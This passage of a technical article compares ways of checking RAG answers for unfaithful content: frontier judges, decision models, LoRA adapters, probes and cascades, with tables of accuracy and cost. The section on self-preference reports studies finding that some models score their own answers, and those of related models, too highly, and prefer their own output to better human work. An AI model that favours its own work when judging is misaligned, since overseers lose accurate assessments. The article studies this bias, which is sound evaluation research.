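A large judge can bring more knowledge and better reading to the task, but it starts from the text alone, without the base model's internal states. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested a current one, gpt-6-sol, on 2,675 RAGTruth answers from all three tasks. They compared it with five "decision models", which return a probability for each of a few fixed verdicts and write no explanation. Three of the six judges had nearly the same balanced accuracy:

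| Judge | Faulty answers missed | Sound answers flagged | Balanced accuracy | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | $4.10 |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | $0.08 |
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | $0.03 |

With gpt-6-sol as the judge, few invented warranty terms would reach the shop's customers, but the shop would lose more than a quarter of its good answers. With pplx, it would keep nearly all the good answers but let through almost a third of the faulty ones. Some of gpt-6-sol's false alarms may be real errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed, and someone would have to reread those answers to find out.

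The error rates imply an F1 of about 76 for gpt-6-sol and 79 for pplx. LettuceDetect, which has 396 million parameters, scored 79.2 on nearly the same answers, so it performed about as well as a frontier judge. However, LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth, while gpt-6-sol used a single untuned prompt and a threshold of 50%.

External judges used to be expensive, but pplx now costs three cents per thousand answers, so few operators would train an adapter just to save money. The remaining reasons to run the check in-house are privacy, independence from a supplier, and avoiding the third of a second that each external call takes.

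An adapter could also handle the easy cases and leave the others to a judge. Liu and colleagues tried this arrangement, called a cascade, using only decision models. The strongest model decided most cases and handed off those where it was least confident. On RAGTruth this raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, 1.9 points above gpt-6-sol, at a small fraction of its cost. A majority vote among three models did worse than the best of them alone. The team used the test answers to choose what share of cases to hand off, but choosing it on separate answers lowered the result by at most half a point.

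A cascade needs a first stage whose confidence helps predict its errors. gpt-6-sol would be a poor choice because, across five kinds of error, it gave at least 90% confidence to 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its mistakes. A calibrated adapter might do better, but neither Liu and colleagues nor IBM has tested one as a first stage.

Several judges can also form a jury. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues trained small models to predict which of ten judges would agree with human experts on a given text, using features such as its length, topic and readability. The system averaged the scores of the judges it expected to be most reliable. Its ratings of summaries and RAG answers matched human ratings more closely than those of any single judge or a fixed jury. Juries of about five to eight judges worked best, so each check needs several calls. Adapters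 on one base model could hardly provide the same variety.

### A LoRA adapter and a judge on the same answers

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct comparison between a trained adapter and a strong judge. The researchers trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on Mistral 7B to detect unfaithful answers and prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, to do the same. Their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, contains answers from three models, and up to six people labelled each sentence. The last three rows divide TRIVIA+ by source length.

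| Test | F1, adapter | F1, judge |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, questions | 67.1 | 61.7 |
| TRIVIA+ | 66.3 | 69.4 |
| Under 1,000 characters | 72.5 | 71.2 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 characters | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Over 5,000 characters | 50.4 | 62.1 |

The adapter and the external judge were close on short and medium texts, but the adapter did much worse on long ones. This is a problem for activated adapters because reusing the cache saves the most computation on long sources. Mistral 7B is an old model, and a newer base model with better long-context training might not have the same weakness. But good results on RAGTruth's short passages don't show that an evaluator will work on fifty-page contracts.

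Chen and colleagues also trained the adapter on labels from a prompted judge instead of human labels. Its F1 on TRIVIA+ fell only from 66.3 to 64.3, although the judge labeled 75% of the answers correctly. Together with ZaandaTeika's result, this supports IBM's decision to train its faithfulness adapter on machine labels.

In another of their tests, on HaluEval, the adapter reached an F1 of 99.6 and the judge 82.5. A model wrote HaluEval's errors on request, and such errors are easy to recognise after training on them, so a high score is weak evidence that the adapter would detect the errors models make unprompted.

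### Which figures share a test and a decision rule

Most of these checkers have an F1 on RAGTruth's question-answering test, which makes it tempting to rank them:

| Checker | F1 | Flags an answer if | Use of RAGTruth's training answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's adapter, Granite 3.2 8B | 72.2 | a sentence scores below 0.1 | none |
| LettuceDetect, large | 70.2 | a token scores above 0.5 | training |
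| LoRA adapter, Mistral 7B | 67.1 | it passes the threshold with the best F1 | training |
| ZaandaTeika's detector | 66.7 | it marks a token | training, with machine labels |
| Best probe, Qwen3 0.6B | 63.7 | it passes a threshold set on validation data | training |
| Qwen3.5-9B, prompted | 62.3 | same | prompt and threshold |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 61.7 | the judge's verdict is "unfaithful" | none |
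| MiniCheck-7B, a dedicated checker | 57.8 | it passes a threshold set on validation data | threshold |
| Granite 4.2 8B, prompted | 54.7 | same | prompt and threshold |

The answers are the same, except for a few that some teams left out. Only the four rows from Volodichev and colleagues (the probe, the two prompted models with thresholds and MiniCheck) share the same decision rules. Chen and colleagues used the most favourable threshold for their adapter, while their judge returned only a verdict.

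The rule for setting the threshold can greatly affect F1. Volodichev and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. On RAGTruth, the two probes ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.871 and 0.866, but their F1 scores were 63.7 and 54.7. A likely reason is that about 31% of RAGTruth's training answers to questions are faulty, compared with 18% of its test answers, so a threshold set on the training answers can easily flag too many test answers. Because the threshold alone can produce a nine-point gap, the order of the top four rows means little. Chance could also affect the order, since the test contains 160 faulty answers and the difference in recall between IBM's adapter and LettuceDetect amounts to about four of them.

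The gap between IBM's adapter and prompted Granite is 17.5 points, about twice that threshold effect. Granite 4.2 is also the newer model, which should have helped the prompt. This is indirect evidence that the adapter detects unfaithful answers better than a prompt does, and it is the best evidence available for IBM's own models.

AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold, and it gives different results. On RAGTruth, prompted Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.909, while the best probe that Volodichev and colleagues trained on the older Qwen3 models reached 0.880, so prompting a newer model worked better there than training an evaluator on an older one. The best probes scored higher than prompted Qwen3.5-9B on HaluBench (0.881 compared with 0.859) and TRIVIA+ (0.824 compared with 0.786). Neither IBM nor Kovács and Recski give an AUROC for this test. IBM reports 0.854 for Granite Guardian, its family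 of separate risk-detection models, but on a different group of RAG benchmarks.

### Whether a model favours its own answers

The usual objection to self-checking is that a model will be too kind to its own work. To measure this, a study has to separate favouritism from quality, because a good model may deserve its own high scores. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and score one another's answers, while three people rated each answer. They then fitted, in simplified form,

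judge's score = constant + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own)

The full version adds terms for differences between judges, the aspect of quality being scored, and models from the same family. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. An answer that people rate at 0.5 then gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if another model did.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers and those of related models too highly. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly than those of other models. Self-preference may still affect current models. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work.

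Neither result settles the question for a trained adapter, because both concern prompted models, whereas an adapter learns from labels that come from outside the base model. If Granite tends to rate its own unsupported sentences too highly, training on those labels corrects the tendency. A constant bonus like the one in the equation would also do limited harm to an evaluator that scores only one model's answers. It raises every score by the same amount, so the order stays the same and a new threshold removes the effect.

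Shared errors are a more serious problem than favouritism. A base model that has learned a false warranty term may write it and then, because of the same error, give it a high certainty score. Training doesn't seem to fix this, judging by the consistent errors that went undetected in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. An external judge that had learned the correct term would detect the mistake.

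False beliefs should matter less for judging faithfulness, because the evidence is in the passages, but an activated adapter could still inherit a misreading. Suppose a passage says that the warranty covers limescale "only in models sold before 2020", and the base model misses the condition. The adapter reuses the base model's cached representation of the passage, so it may miss the condition too. An ordinary adapter or an external judge would process the passage itself. This mechanism is plausible, but none of these studies tests for it.

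Using a separate model doesn't guarantee independent errors, because errors also spread through labels. Chen and colleagues tested a judge with three examples in its prompt. Its F1 was 92.9 against labels from a prompted judge, apparently the same model, and 69.2 against human labels. A small detector trained on a large judge's labels can also learn the judge's mistakes, and an operator who uses both might then take their agreement as confirmation.

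### The missing experiment

Each of these studies makes part of the comparison an operator needs. Volodichev and colleagues tested prompted models, dedicated checkers and probes under one rule, but no LoRA adapter and no frontier judge. Chen and colleagues included a LoRA adapter and a strong judge, but did not report how well Mistral 7B performed with only a prompt. IBM compared its faithfulness adapter only with older checkers. In all three, other models had written most or all of the answers, so the results can't show how well an adapter catches its own base model's errors.

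A full test would start with several thousand answers, half from Granite and half from another model, to questions with both short and long sources. People would label every sentence. Five checkers would score the same answers: an ordinary adapter, an activated adapter trained on the same data, Granite with a well-chosen prompt at the end of the conversation, a small detector and a frontier judge. Each would get a threshold that flags, say, 5% of sound answers in a validation set with the same share of faulty answers as the test. Readers could then directly compare the share of faulty answers that each checker finds. The results should also include the cost per thousand answers, along with the processing and memory that each checker adds to a server that has just written the answer.

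The most informative result would be how many faulty answers the adapter and the judge both miss. IBM's adapter missed about 36 of the 160 faulty answers in RAGTruth. If a judge missed 9 and its errors were independent of the adapter's, both would miss about 2 (36 × 9 / 160), so adding the adapter would catch 7 of the judge's 9 misses. If the adapter missed the same 9, adding it would catch none of them. With so few misses, chance variation could obscure an overlap between these extremes, so the test needs closer to 1,000 faulty answers.

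Comparing the two halves would show whether sharing a base model causes the problem. If the adapter and prompted Granite miss many more of Granite's errors than the other model's, but the external judge doesn't, the shared weights are probably responsible. If the activated adapter misses more of Granite's errors than the ordinary adapter does, the cached representations of the passages are a likely cause.

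Testing certainty would require a second set of answers, graded for correctness. The judge's and the prompted model's probabilities should be calibrated on the same held-out grades, because the adapter's training already includes calibration and comparing uncalibrated probabilities would favour it. At gpt-6-sol's prices, judging 5,000 answers of RAGTruth's length would cost about $20, so nearly all the expense would be human labelling and grading.
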